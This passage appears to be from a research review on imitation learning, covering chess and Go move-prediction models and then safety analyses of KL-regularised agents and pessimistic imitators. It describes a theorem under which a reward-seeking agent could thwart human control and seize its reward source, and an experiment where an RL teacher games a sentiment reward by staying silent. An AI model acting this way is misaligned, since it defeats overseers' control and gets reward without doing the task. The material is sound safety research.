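A better network can also improve predictions without search. Maia-2, the successor to the original models, used one network for all ratings. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) explains that it put everyone rated above 2000 into a single skill group, so it could not distinguish a good club player from a world champion. Maia-3 takes exact ratings as input. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest version of Maia-3 matches 57.1% of human moves on Allie's test positions, more than Allie does with search, and has fewer than a quarter as many parameters.

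The improvement over earlier models without search was greatest for very strong players, at up to five percentage points. Monroe and colleagues suggest that weak players are inconsistent, so much of the loss in predicting them is unavoidable. Strong players are more consistent, but their reasons are harder to learn, so a better model can improve more on them. If this is right, low log loss on experts is possible in principle, and the remaining errors come at least partly from the model.

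### Matilda

Carlson's July 2026 paper gives the most direct evidence that calculation accounts for some of these errors. Its model, Matilda, starts from a 23-million-parameter version of Maia-3, whose weights stay fixed, and takes its 16 most likely moves in each position. The chess engine Stockfish then searches each move to a depth of about 14 half-moves. A small additional network receives Maia-3's assessment of the position and Stockfish's score and ranking for each move, and adjusts the moves' probabilities.

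The additional network learns by minimising log loss on human moves, so it has to learn how often experts choose what the engine recommends and doesn't simply copy the engine. Before training, its adjustments are all zero, so Matilda's predictions are identical to Maia-3's.

Carlson also trained pairs of smaller models on the same data from players rated above 2800, to separate the effect of search from that of extra training. One model in each pair received the engine's scores and the other did not. Carlson repeated this with Lc0, an engine that searches quite differently. The table gives the reduction in log loss, comparing the full model with Maia-3 and each smaller model that received scores with its partner that did not.

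| Rating | Test decisions | Full Matilda | Stockfish pair | Lc0 pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2500–2600 | 723,280 | 0.5% | – | – |
| 2600–2700 | 283,467 | 0.6% | – | – |
| 2700–2800 | 113,470 | 0.6% | – | – |
| 2800–2900 | 313,492 | 4.3% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 2900–3000 | 89,426 | 11.9% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 3000+ | 36,650 | 21.9% | 9.6% | 6.6% |

At ratings of 3000 and above, the average log loss fell from 1.165 to 0.910 nats, which means the geometric mean probability of the move played rose from 31% to 40%. The loss still fell by 20.9% after Carlson removed positions in which the same player had made the same move in the training data. Giving the model the player's identity reduced the loss by only about another 1%.

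The jump at 2800 is partly an artefact of which games were searched. Carlson ran Stockfish on all games by players rated above 2800, but below that rating only on slower "rapid" games, which are a small minority. Most test positions from players rated 2500 to 2800 therefore had no search results, so the gains of under 1% there don't show that these players' calculations are easy to predict. Jacob and colleagues had already found a gain of 1.5% at a rating of only 1900.

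#### Where the natural move fails

Comparing the paired models also shows which positions benefit from access to the search. Carlson counted Maia-3's most probable move, chosen without search, as refuted if Stockfish scored it at least a pawn worse than the best candidate. In 886 test positions, that move was refuted and the human played Stockfish's first choice. Access to the search reduced log loss in these positions by 41%.

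That figure is less impressive than it looks, because it covers only positions where the human agreed with the engine. Any model that shifts probability towards the engine's choice will do well on those and worse on the others. In the 1,673 positions where the favourite was refuted but the human did not play Stockfish's first choice, log loss rose by 3.8%. Carlson describes these as cases where the human found some third move, but they must also include many where the human played the refuted favourite, because by Carlson's own count players at this level avoid it only 69% of the time.

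Combining the two groups gives a fairer measure. Positions with a refuted favourite made up 5% of the total but contributed 32% of the net improvement from search, about six times their share. One would expect this if imitators put too much probability on natural-looking mistakes. The other 68% came from positions where the favourite was sound, so search also helps in choosing between reasonable moves.

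Carlson's figures imply that in the 886 positions, the search-free model gave the experts' moves a probability of roughly 14% (again a geometric mean), and that adding search raised this to about 31%. The search-free model did underestimate these moves, but by far less than the factor of 10,000 that AlphaGo's famous figures might suggest. Because these are averages, the estimates for some individual moves could have been much further off.

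Matilda's gain was larger when players had under 10 seconds left (4.1%) than when they had over a minute (2.6%). This fits the calculation view badly, because players in a hurry have less time to calculate. A likely reason is that Maia-3's training data left out moves made under time pressure, so its predictions for those moves had more room to improve.

#### Moves outside the top sixteen

Matilda's additional network can adjust only the 16 candidate moves. These included the move played in 99.9% of decisions by players rated 2500 to 2800, and in 99.7% at 3000 and above. Carlson's choice of 16 is therefore reasonable for predicting ordinary play, but it misses about one move in 320 by elite players. Over a career, a player makes many such moves, and nobody has checked how many are brilliant rather than mistakes.

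Moves in the top 16 can also differ widely in probability. A typical middlegame position has 30 or 40 legal moves, so the list includes a large share of them, and the last few may have probabilities far below 1%. When the human's move ranked between sixth and sixteenth, Matilda reduced log loss by 4.3%. If Maia-3 gave such a move 1%, an average improvement would raise it to only about 1.2%. Most of these positions had no search results, so the 4.3% figure probably understates what search could do.

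### The same test in Go

Go is a useful check because its strongest human players are well represented in the records. Carlson repeated the experiment with KataGo's human-imitation network in place of Maia-3 and a KataGo search in place of Stockfish. Search reduced log loss by 1.8% on professional games from 2014 and 2015 and by 2.2% on games from 2025. Jacob and colleagues obtained a similar reduction of 2.1% with a different network and search method.

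The earlier games predate AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, so the professionals could not have memorised moves from superhuman programs, and their agreement with the search must have come from their own skill. In the 2025 games, the network's most probable move was at least a point worse than the best candidate in about a quarter of positions, and these positions contributed 56% of the net improvement.

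There was no measurable gain for amateurs, even at 7 dan and above. But Carlson searched each candidate separately for the professionals, while for the amateurs a single search covered all the candidates and left about two thirds of them without a score. The amateurs may well calculate things that the network misses, and the experiment could have failed to detect this.

### Engine accounts among the experts

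Estimates of elite players' behaviour depend on whether the records contain only human games. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg wrote that the Lichess database was "virtually entirely composed of genuine human games". That seems to hold for the club players they studied, but Carlson found that it does not hold for the highest-rated accounts. Accounts that Lichess labels as bots, or has flagged for breaking its terms of service, made up 12–42% of the unfiltered data at ratings of 2800–2900, 59–77% at 2900–3000 and 76–98% at 3000 and above. After Carlson removed them, only 154 human accounts remained in the main set of games from players rated over 3000.

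An imitator trained on the unfiltered games would mostly learn how engines play. Suppose engines make 90% of the recorded moves. If every engine finds a certain hidden move but only 5% of human experts do, the move's frequency in the data is 90.5%, about 18 times the human rate. A move that half of the experts play and no engine does would appear only 5% of the time, a tenth of the human rate. Testing calibration on more games from the same source would not reveal the problem, because the model could be perfectly calibrated to that mix of players. The engine moves would also hide the calculation gap, since an imitator of engines gives high probability to moves that engines find.

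Monroe and colleagues describe how they balanced Maia-3's training games by rating, but they don't mention removing engine accounts. Some of Matilda's advantage at the top could therefore come from its cleaner data. Cleaner data can't be the main reason, because the search-free models learned from the same filtered games as Matilda and improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%.

Filtering also can't remove cheats whom Lichess has not caught. A person who secretly consults an engine will often avoid a natural mistake and play Stockfish's first choice, which is the pattern that Carlson attributes to human calculation. The test group above 3000 contained only 105 players, and ten of them made 39% of the decisions, so a few cheats could have inflated the gain. However, 91% of the players were individually easier to predict with Matilda, and the Go professionals of 2014 could not have cheated in this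 way. The effect is real, but its size for the best chess players is uncertain.

### Scarce data and small networks

Defenders of likelihood training can reply that Maia-3 simply had too few elite games to learn from. Its training divided games into 22 rating groups of roughly equal size, with a single group for everything above 2600, so the network had little basis for distinguishing a 2700-rated player from a 3200-rated one. When Carlson raised the rating inputs from 2400 to 3200 in one middlegame position, the probability of the top move fell from 0.65 to 0.27, a change that the training data could hardly justify.

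The paired models count against this explanation but do not rule it out. Extra elite games alone produced the 0.5% gain, while adding search produced up to 9.6% more. But the search-free models kept Maia-3's weights fixed and trained only the small network on top. If Maia-3 had not learned to recognise some tactic, the small network probably could not learn it from a summary of the position. A fairer test would train a whole large network on the elite games. Carlson reports no search-free version of the fully trained Matilda, so we can't tell how much of the 21.9% gain is due to search. Gains were smaller in Go, where the games were closer to what KataGo's network was trained on, which suggests that poor elite data accounts for some of the gain in chess.

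A stronger objection is that Matilda used the smaller version of Maia-3, and the larger one might already have contained some of what Stockfish supplied. Monroe and colleagues found that making Maia-3 larger helped several times more for strong play than for weak play. In Carlson's tests on rapid games, going from 23 to 79 million parameters raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points for players rated 900 to 1200 and by 2.4 points for those rated 2500 to 2800.

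A single pass through a network can do much of what looks like calculation. Monroe and colleagues trained a related network, with 191 million parameters, on games that the engine Leela Chess Zero had played against itself using search. Without searching, this network solved 93.5% of 10,000 chess puzzles, while one with 4 million parameters solved 64%. Puzzles usually depend on the kind of tactic that imitators are supposed to miss, so the larger network had evidently learned to recognise the results of many calculations.

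But it learned from targets much more informative than human records. Self-play data can show how much of a search went to each move in a position, while a human game shows only the move played. The supply of human games is also limited. Zhang and colleagues found that doubling Allie's size raised accuracy by 0.3 points, while halving its data lowered it by 1.0, and concluded that data was the main constraint. A larger network also doesn't necessarily perform more steps in sequence. All versions of Maia-3 have eight layers, regardless of how far ahead the player had to look.

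Larger models will therefore probably close some of the calculation gap. Carlson's experiments used only one size of Maia-3, so they don't show whether Stockfish's scores would still improve predictions as much if the underlying imitator were several times larger. If the gain shrank steadily with size, the optimistic view would be much better supported.

### The missing calibration test

The papers on Maia, Allie, Maia-3 and Matilda, and the one by Jacob and colleagues, do not report calibration for moves given a probability below 1%. Most of them emphasise top-choice accuracy, which cannot show this calibration because it depends only on which move the model ranks first. Average log loss also reveals almost nothing about such moves.

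Zhang and colleagues give one figure for a part of the tail where the correct probability is known. Allie can assign probability to 1,968 moves, most of which are illegal in any given position. People never play illegal moves on Lichess, so the correct probability is zero. Allie gave these moves a total of 0.2%, an average of about one in a million each. In randomly generated positions where the king was in check, the total rose to 4.1%. Software can remove this error by excluding illegal moves, but no equally simple filter exists for legal moves that no expert would play.

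Allie's test set, with 884,049 positions, is large enough for an ordinary calibration test. If each position contained ten legal moves with predicted probabilities close to 0.0001, and the model were calibrated, people should have played about 884 of those moves, enough to measure their overall frequency to within about 3%. To test the claim about calculation, researchers could then look only at the improbable moves that an engine ranks first. If these were 1% of the improbable moves, the model would predict that people played about nine of them. If experts found such moves ten times as often as predicted, they would have played about 88.

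## The view that a safe lower bound should replace an accurate estimate

Supporters of the optimistic view and the calculation view disagree about how accurate an imitator's probabilities are, but both groups treat accuracy as the goal. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that accuracy can be the wrong goal for safety, because an agent that seeks reward can single out the acts whose probabilities are too high. They would therefore prefer an imitator that never gives an act more probability than a human would, even if it often gives much less.

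The argument concerns a standard way of training language models, in which developers use reinforcement learning to increase the reward a base model earns. Because the reward only roughly matches what they want, they add a penalty that grows as the agent departs from the base model. The usual penalty is based on the KL divergence D(π‖β), where π is the agent's distribution over actions and β is the base model's.

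This penalty is ln(1/b) nats for an agent that always takes an act to which the imitator gives probability b. It is 4.6 nats when b is 1%, 9.2 nats when b is 0.01%, and infinite when b is zero. If the imitator gives a probability of 0.01% to something humans would never do, an agent allowed a penalty of 10 nats can do it every time. Training the imitator does little to prevent such errors, since they barely raise its log loss.

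### Why a good imitator leaves the price too low

Let τ, β and π be the distributions of the trusted human, the imitator and the agent. Training the imitator makes D(τ‖β) small, and the penalty makes D(π‖β) small, but together these do not ensure that D(π‖τ), the agent's distance from the human, is small. Cohen and colleagues prove this with an example in which the human's coin never lands heads, while the imitator's and the agent's coins both land heads 0.5% of the time. D(π‖β) is then zero and D(τ‖β) is about 0.005 nats, but D(π‖τ) is infinite, because the agent sometimes does what the human never does. This agent is no worse than the imitator, but one that sought heads could get it on every toss with a D(π‖β) of 5.3 nats per toss.

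More data would lower the imitator's 0.5% estimate, but the penalty for the act, which is the negative log of its probability, grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. Suppose a Bayesian imitator starts by treating every frequency of an act, from never to always, as equally likely. After n comparable decisions in which nobody takes the act, it gives the act a probability of 1/(n + 2) on the next one. The penalty is 9.2 nats after 10,000 such decisions, and reaching 20 nats takes 485 million.

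This imitator has made no mistake, because ten thousand refusals are compatible with a frequency of 1 in 20,000 and its estimate has to allow for that. In a new situation, where none of the recorded decisions is clearly comparable, the estimate has to allow for much higher frequencies.

### The theorem on new situations

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an imitator based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction that no computer can carry out exactly. The imitator considers every program that makes probabilistic predictions. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so simpler programs start with more weight. The imitator adjusts these weights according to how well each program has fitted the data so far, then takes the weighted average of the programs' predictions. The theorem also uses Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length in bits of the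 shortest program that computes x.

Suppose the imitator has learned from a record of human actions, and then some event E happens for the first time. E can be any condition on the history that a program can check. Let U be the agent's utility function, for example the sum of its rewards, and let v be any level of expected utility below the best achievable. The theorem shows that some policy does better than v while its KL divergence from the imitator, over the whole of the agent's remaining life, is less than

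Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) + d bits.

Here ξ is the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far, and d is a constant that covers the code for a search and a few conditional statements.

The proof begins with a program that searches for a policy better than v. For each model in the imitator's class, Cohen and colleagues construct a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts that the human will follow the policy the search found. The twin's program is at most Δ bits longer than the original's, so the twin starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. That ratio stays the same until E happens, because the two models make identical predictions up to then.

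When E first happens, the twins together therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and all of them predict the high-reward policy. So the imitator gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that this policy gives it. The log ratio of these two probabilities can never exceed Δ bits, so neither can the KL divergence, however long the agent acts.

Whether this is alarming depends on what an agent must do to get high reward. Cohen and colleagues consider a setting in which an agent can permanently secure near-maximal reward only by thwarting human control and taking over the source of the reward. The theorem applies even if the human in the data would never do this.

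It also depends on the size of Δ. A search program of only 200 bytes would be 1,600 bits, or about 1,100 nats. That gives less protection than it seems to, because the budget in the theorem covers the agent's whole lifetime. An agent allowed 0.01 nats per token would accumulate 1,100 nats in 110,000 tokens, and it could save them by imitating the base model exactly until something new happened.

Changing the penalty would not help. Total variation distance, a common alternative, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. If that distance were limited to 1%, the agent could still, 1% of the time, do something humans never do, even if the imitator were perfect. A finite KL divergence from a perfect imitator rules out such acts. Cohen and colleagues therefore keep the KL penalty and look for a different imitator.

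### Why more data barely helps here

The amount of training data does not appear in Δ. It matters only through K(E), because a longer history leaves fewer simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so it is eventually smaller than the logarithm of the logarithm of the history's length.

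Their proof uses a trivial kind of event, the arrival of a particular time step. Most large numbers need long descriptions, but some, such as ten to the power of a trillion, have very short ones. There is always a future time step with a short description, however long the history already is, and a program can predict that people will behave differently from then on.

The idealisation is also least convincing here. A real network presumably gives very little weight to people changing their behaviour at a round-numbered time step. Cohen and colleagues reply that the problem has practical versions, since developers of self-driving cars keep meeting road conditions that their enormous datasets do not contain. They also cite an argument that neural networks generalise well because they favour short programs, as Solomonoff induction does. If so, a network might also be slow to rule out simple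 behaviour in new situations, as Solomonoff induction is, but that needs testing.

### A teacher that learns to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight base model that was close to the state of the art at the time. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A small sentiment classifier scored each of the student's replies from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the agent received the score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. Mixtral was also the base distribution for the KL limit on the agent.

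The usual method applies a constant penalty per nat of KL divergence. When they tried this, a small penalty had no effect once the agent found a high-reward strategy, and a large one stopped it from learning at all. They instead built a network whose total KL divergence over an episode could not exceed a set limit, and gradually raised this limit during training to either 10 or 20 nats. They trained three agents with a final limit of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it got much less reward than the others.

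With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Empty replies are short, so many fit into an episode, and the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. With 10 nats, the agent could not change the spacing or guarantee silence, but it used nearly all 10 to move the conversation in that direction, with moderate success.

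Most of the divergence from Mixtral came in the first few empty replies. Once a transcript contains several silent turns, Mixtral itself predicts more of them, so continued silence adds almost no divergence. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the episode length but kept the same total divergence budget, the agent was silent about as often as before at 10 nats and more often at 20. A limit that looks strict per token can therefore still allow a complete change of behaviour, and the researchers advise developers to watch the total.

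They also had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons each side won, with 95% confidence intervals of two to five percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats v. base model | 11.3% v. 88.7% | 4.0% v. 96.0% |
| 10 nats v. base model | 15.3% v. 84.7% | 29.0% v. 71.0% |
| 20 nats v. 10 nats | 17.7% v. 82.3% | 14.3% v. 85.7% |

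The experiment shows that an agent can easily push a base model into a simple pattern and keep it there. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it does not test the part of the theorem in which a policy is simple because it is optimal, since silence is simple whether or not it earns reward.

#### The inference from 22,000

Cohen and colleagues' claim that Mixtral overestimates the probability of silence depends on how often people stay silent. If all of an agent's transcripts are of a certain kind, and the agent is within 10 nats of the human data, then at least one human conversation in about 22,000 (e¹⁰) must be of that kind. They find it implausible that even one recorded teacher in 22,000 repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the agent is more than 10 nats from the human data, although it is within 10 nats of Mixtral.

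They judged this frequency without measuring it. The web contains damaged transcripts, blank templates and scripts with missing lines, and a base model learns from these as well as from real lessons. The relevant frequency also depends on how the conversation starts, and after a few blank turns, more may be quite likely.

The figure of 22,000 also assumes that nearly all of the agent's transcripts are strange. If only half were, the agent could be within 10 nats of the data even if just one in two billion conversations in the data were strange. For an agent that uses all of its 20 nats to be silent every time, the threshold would be one in 485 million, and nobody has reliable intuitions about frequencies that low. Mixtral probably gives too much probability to mutual silence, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

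### The pessimistic imitator

The imitator that Cohen and colleagues recommend comes from an earlier paper by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. This imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns it. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the human to choose the action.

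The imitator ranks models by posterior weight, the probability that each is correct given the data so far. It treats a model as plausible if that model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more models and makes the imitator more cautious.

For example, suppose there are three plausible models, with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, and only two possible actions, a rare act and an ordinary alternative.

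| | Rare act | Alternative | Request for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (60%) | 0.02 | 0.98 | – |
| Model B (30%) | 0.001 | 0.999 | – |
| Model C (10%) | 0.0005 | 0.9995 | – |
| Bayesian average | 0.0124 | 0.9876 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.0005 | 0.98 | 0.0195 |

If the rare act is harmful and Model C is correct, the Bayesian average constrains an agent too weakly. An agent that always takes the act has a KL divergence of only 4.4 nats from the average, compared with 7.6 nats from the human. Using the pessimistic imitator instead of the average raises the divergence back to 7.6 nats.

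This works whenever the true model is in the plausible set. The pessimistic probabilities are then never higher than the human's, so an agent whose KL divergence from the pessimistic imitator is within some limit is within the same limit of the human. Any finite limit rules out an act that the human would never take, because its probability is zero. Cohen and colleagues summarise the resulting rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

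Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the weight given to the true model before any data is seen. For example, if w is 0.001, setting α to 0.00001 makes that probability at least 99%. But developers would have to guess w, and the paper gives no general method for doing so.

#### What happens to a rare skilled act

Now suppose that the rare act is a brilliant move and Model A is correct. The human plays it once in 50 such decisions, but the imitator plays it only once in 2,000. Requests for help recover little of the difference, because they are no more likely when the brilliant move is called for. The human makes 1.95% of the decisions and plays the move in 2% of those, so the total probability is about 0.0009, less than a twentieth of the human rate.

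Requests do provide data that can eventually correct this. If the models start with equal weights and α is 0.001, removing Model B from the plausible set takes about 170 human decisions on average. The imitator learns only from the human's decisions, so at this rate of requests it would need nearly 9,000 decisions in all, including its own. A smaller α would make this slower and could also let very unlikely models into the set. If one of these gave the move a probability of zero, the imitator would never play it unaided.

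The pessimistic imitator will probably most underestimate the probability of moves that experts find by calculation. A model that calculates and one that does not will disagree about these moves, and the pessimistic imitator uses the lower estimate. This may be tolerable for an agent that seeks reward. In the example, the KL divergence needed to play the move rises from 3.9 to 7.6 nats, so an agent could still play it if its divergence limit were high enough and its reward were higher for good moves. A system that samples directly from the pessimistic imitator cannot compensate for the lower probability in this way.

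The minimum also fails as a safe bound if all the plausible models make the same error. If none of them can detect that a natural-looking capture loses the queen, they may all assign the capture a probability of 99%, and so will the pessimistic imitator.

#### How often it asks for help

If θ is the probability of a request at each step, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum of θ³ over an infinite lifetime is at most

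|A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions. Requests therefore become rarer, but they need not stop. A request probability of 1/√t at step t satisfies a bound of this kind, and it produces about 2,000 requests in the first million steps and 20,000 in the first 100 million.

The bound is too large to be useful in practice. With two actions, w at 0.001 and α at 0.00001, it is about 5 × 10¹⁹. Actual performance can be far better. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, and gave the imitator about half a million candidate models of the agent. Over 32,768 time steps, of which about 12,000 called for a recommendation, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average. No client quit in any of the 20 runs. But the experiment guaranteed that the true model was among the candidates, and every candidate had the same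 simple form.

### Why imitation alone may still be safe

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) that an advanced imitator of humans would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they had. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would be easy to tell apart from any human, and training works to remove that kind of error.

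This is consistent with the theorem, in which an imitator always gives some probability to a policy that could be catastrophic, because sampling from the imitator differs from optimising against it. If Δ is 100 bits, the theorem guarantees the policy a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰. A system that samples from the imitator may never follow the policy, but an agent that seeks reward can follow it every time with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 69 nats.

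The same distinction explains how Cohen and Hutter answer one of the six objections they consider. David Krueger suggested that an imitator might learn to pursue human goals optimally, because "achieve X" is a simpler description of behaviour than "achieve X as a human would". They reply that a model has to fit the whole dataset, and that one predicting ordinary human behaviour in most contexts and optimal behaviour in a few would be oddly cumbersome. The twins in the theorem are cumbersome in the same way. Their extra complexity makes them unlikely enough for safe sampling but does not eliminate them.

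Most of the other objections involve a goal-directed subroutine inside the imitator taking over its outputs. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a subroutine would have no reason to model effects outside the computation, and that training would probably gradually remove it because it does not improve predictions.

Even if they are right, the safety of sampling depends on the number of samples. An act with a probability of one in a billion per decision would happen about a thousand times in a trillion decisions. Cohen and Hutter's case requires the probability of catastrophe to be much smaller than one in a billion, and nobody has measured that probability.

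A commenter on the forum post where Grilo (2024) shared the paper accepted its conclusion but not its main argument. They argued that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to, so the historical record is evidence of people's abilities but very little evidence of their intentions. In their view, there are no data on what humans would do with unprecedented power. The commenter thought imitators would probably be safe because imitators would not become that powerful.

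The objection is good, and it fits Cohen and Hutter's own theory. Having unprecedented power is a new situation, so plausible models of human behaviour should disagree about it. A pessimistic imitator would then ask a human what to do, but this helps only if that person can be trusted with the power. The objection is weaker against the claim about extinction, since few people seem to want everyone they know to die.

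### Attempts to make pessimism practical

Nobody can search all the programs that might describe a human. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda note that their imitator becomes computable if it considers only programs that run in linear time, but there would still be far too many to search. An obvious shortcut is to train several networks and use the lowest probability that any of them gives an action. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant hypothesis. Networks with the same architecture and training data may well make the same mistakes.

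The closest practical method so far is an algorithm from Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. Its purpose is to combine several models when some of them may be malicious. The algorithm draws a candidate output from one of the models at random and accepts it with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities the models give it) / (average of all their probabilities).

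If the algorithm accepts nothing after R rounds, it abstains. With s = 1 and R = 1, it produces each output with exactly the lowest probability that any model gives that output. For the three models in the example, it would produce the rare act with probability 0.0005 and the alternative with probability 0.98, and would abstain with probability 0.0195. The algorithm only needs to sample from the models and read their probabilities, which existing language models allow.

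A second round would cut the chance of abstaining to 0.0004 but raise the rare act's probability only to 0.00051. Repeated attempts therefore reduce requests for help without restoring the skilled act.

Long texts are harder to handle. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, and that the overlap can shrink exponentially with length. The pessimistic imitator has the same problem when it works token by token. If it asked for help with probability 0.0195 at each token, it would finish a 1,000-token text without help about once in 360 million attempts.

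*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the algorithm so that it abstains less often. When every candidate has failed, the new version tosses a coin and either abstains or returns one of the rejected candidates. This change loses the lower bound. With one round and s = 1, the rare act in the example would have a probability of about 0.0038, nearly eight times the lowest model's estimate.

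Developers could also apply pessimism to the reward. In the experiments of *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained on a pessimistic reward performed better without a KL penalty than with one, even though it moved far from the base model. The penalty had excluded good policies. Any limit based on what humans might do has this drawback, because a useful goal, such as curing a disease, may require steps that no human would take.

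The most recent proposal, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), does not estimate human behaviour. Its agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a reward as low as −L is possible. After a run of good rewards, the agent expects that trying something new could improve its rewards only slightly but might make them far worse. If its expected value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. With L at 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough for the mentor to take over.

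Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent's own optimising policy never brings about a given simple event before a mentor has done so. The required L doubles with each extra bit of the event's complexity. The guarantee covers good events as well as bad ones, so the agent could not be the first to achieve something beyond its mentors' abilities if a short program could recognise the achievement. This agent is not computable either, and they leave practical approximations to future work.

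## Whether scale corrects language models' errors on rare text

If an imitator misjudges rare acts only because it has seen too few of them, more data and larger models should remove the errors, as the optimistic view predicts. Scale should help less if the errors come from calculations that a network can't do in a single pass. Language models are well suited to testing this because researchers can compare base models with 14 million to 72 billion parameters. However, a typing error or an obscure place name can be as improbable as the decisive step of a proof, and most of the evidence concerns rare text, very little of which is skilled.

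Nobody knows the true probability of a sentence in a natural language, so LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, treated a language model's probabilities as the truth. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2, an early OpenAI model design, on 1.5 million sentences from the web, then trained new models on sentences sampled from that model. For each of 500,000 further sentences, they measured the error as ln q(x) − ln p(x), where p(x) is the first model's probability for sentence x and q(x) is the new model's.

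After training on a million sentences, the new models underestimated the probability of most test sentences, and their errors were largest for the rarest ones. In a longer experiment, each model was trained on 500,000 fresh sentences in each of 60 rounds, 30 million in total. The error fell at first and then levelled off. To find out which strings had received the missing probability, LeBrun and colleagues made up to 30 random edits to each test sentence by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. The model overestimated the probability of the heavily edited strings.

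### Which of these findings hold up

The underestimation itself tells us little. For sentences drawn from the true language, the average error is

E[ln q(x) − ln p(x)] = −D(p‖q),

which is never positive and is zero only for a perfect model. Every imperfect model therefore underestimates sentences on average by this measure, whatever is wrong with it. The same can happen within a group of equally rare sentences even if the model gives the group the right total probability. Suppose two sentences each have a true probability of one in a million, and the model gives them 1.5 and 0.5 in a million. The total is correct, but the average error is −0.14 nats.

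The larger errors on rare sentences are more informative, but length explains some of them. Errors add up over tokens, so a model that underestimates log-probability by 0.05 nats per token will be about 1 nat too low on a 20-token sentence and 3 nats too low on a 60-token one. Longer sentences also tend to be less probable. LeBrun and colleagues checked for this by multiplying the average error per token by sentence length, and found that the actual errors on long sentences were larger still. A constant error per token therefore can't explain the whole effect, but the rest could come from predictions getting worse later in a sentence. Comparing rare and common sentences of the same length would have been a better test.

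The sign of the error can't explain the levelling off, because the average error could have approached zero. The new models also included a GPT-2 of the same size as the one that defined the language, so a perfect fit was possible in principle. But the researchers judged the plateau partly by the change from one round to the next, which would be tiny even if the error were still falling. If the error were proportional to n^(−0.3), where n is the number of sentences, the last of the 60 rounds would have reduced it by only 0.5%, while a hundred times more data would have reduced it by three quarters.

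Their own results show that a better fit was possible. Perplexity, the exponential of the log loss per token, was 21.6 for the medium model trained on 30 million sentences, but 20.9 for a medium GPT-2 pretrained on ordinary web text and fine-tuned on only one million. So 30 million sentences, a tiny amount of data by current standards, was too few to reveal a limit of the architecture.

The most secure finding is that the model overestimates the probability of ill-formed strings. The researchers did not choose these strings by the model's probabilities, so the formula above does not imply this result. The result also held for short strings of random tokens, and when a different GPT-2 served as the true language. One would expect it from limited data, because a string's absence from 30 million sentences can't show whether its probability is one in a billion or one in 10⁹⁰.

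These errors matter to Cohen and colleagues because their reward-seeking agent looks for acts whose probability the imitator overestimates. However, a log ratio doesn't show how much probability is involved. A string with a true probability of e⁻²⁰⁰ remains negligible even if the model makes it a thousand times more likely. Such strings could have a large total probability only if there were an enormous number of them.

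### Why improvement is slow when data are heavy-tailed

The text a model generates gives some idea of that total. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared the entropy of text that models generate with their log loss on human text. The two are equal for a perfect model. If the entropy is higher than the log loss, the model's text is more random than its performance on human text would justify.

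They begin with a toy model of how this happens. Training data consist of m tokens drawn from a power law, in which the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. The model generates tokens at the rates it saw in training. But once it produces a token that appeared only once in the data, it has no idea how to continue, and all its later tokens come from a much more random distribution. The chance of going wrong at each step is the share of training tokens that appeared exactly once, which is the Good-Turing estimate again. For α above 1 and an unlimited vocabulary, this share is proportional to

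m^(1/α − 1).

When α is close to 1, the exponent is close to zero and more data barely reduces the error, because a larger sample keeps introducing new tokens that appear only once. If α is 1.5, the exponent is −1/3, and halving the error takes eight times as much data. If α is 1.1, it takes about 2,000 times as much.

Cao and colleagues then tested four families of base models, two older (Pythia and Llama 2) and two newer (Llama 3 and Qwen2.5), with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 Wikipedia passages, 5,000 short stories and 5,000 solutions to programming problems. The table gives the exponent at which the gap between entropy and log loss scaled with model size.

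| Text | α | Predicted exponent | Older families | Newer families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
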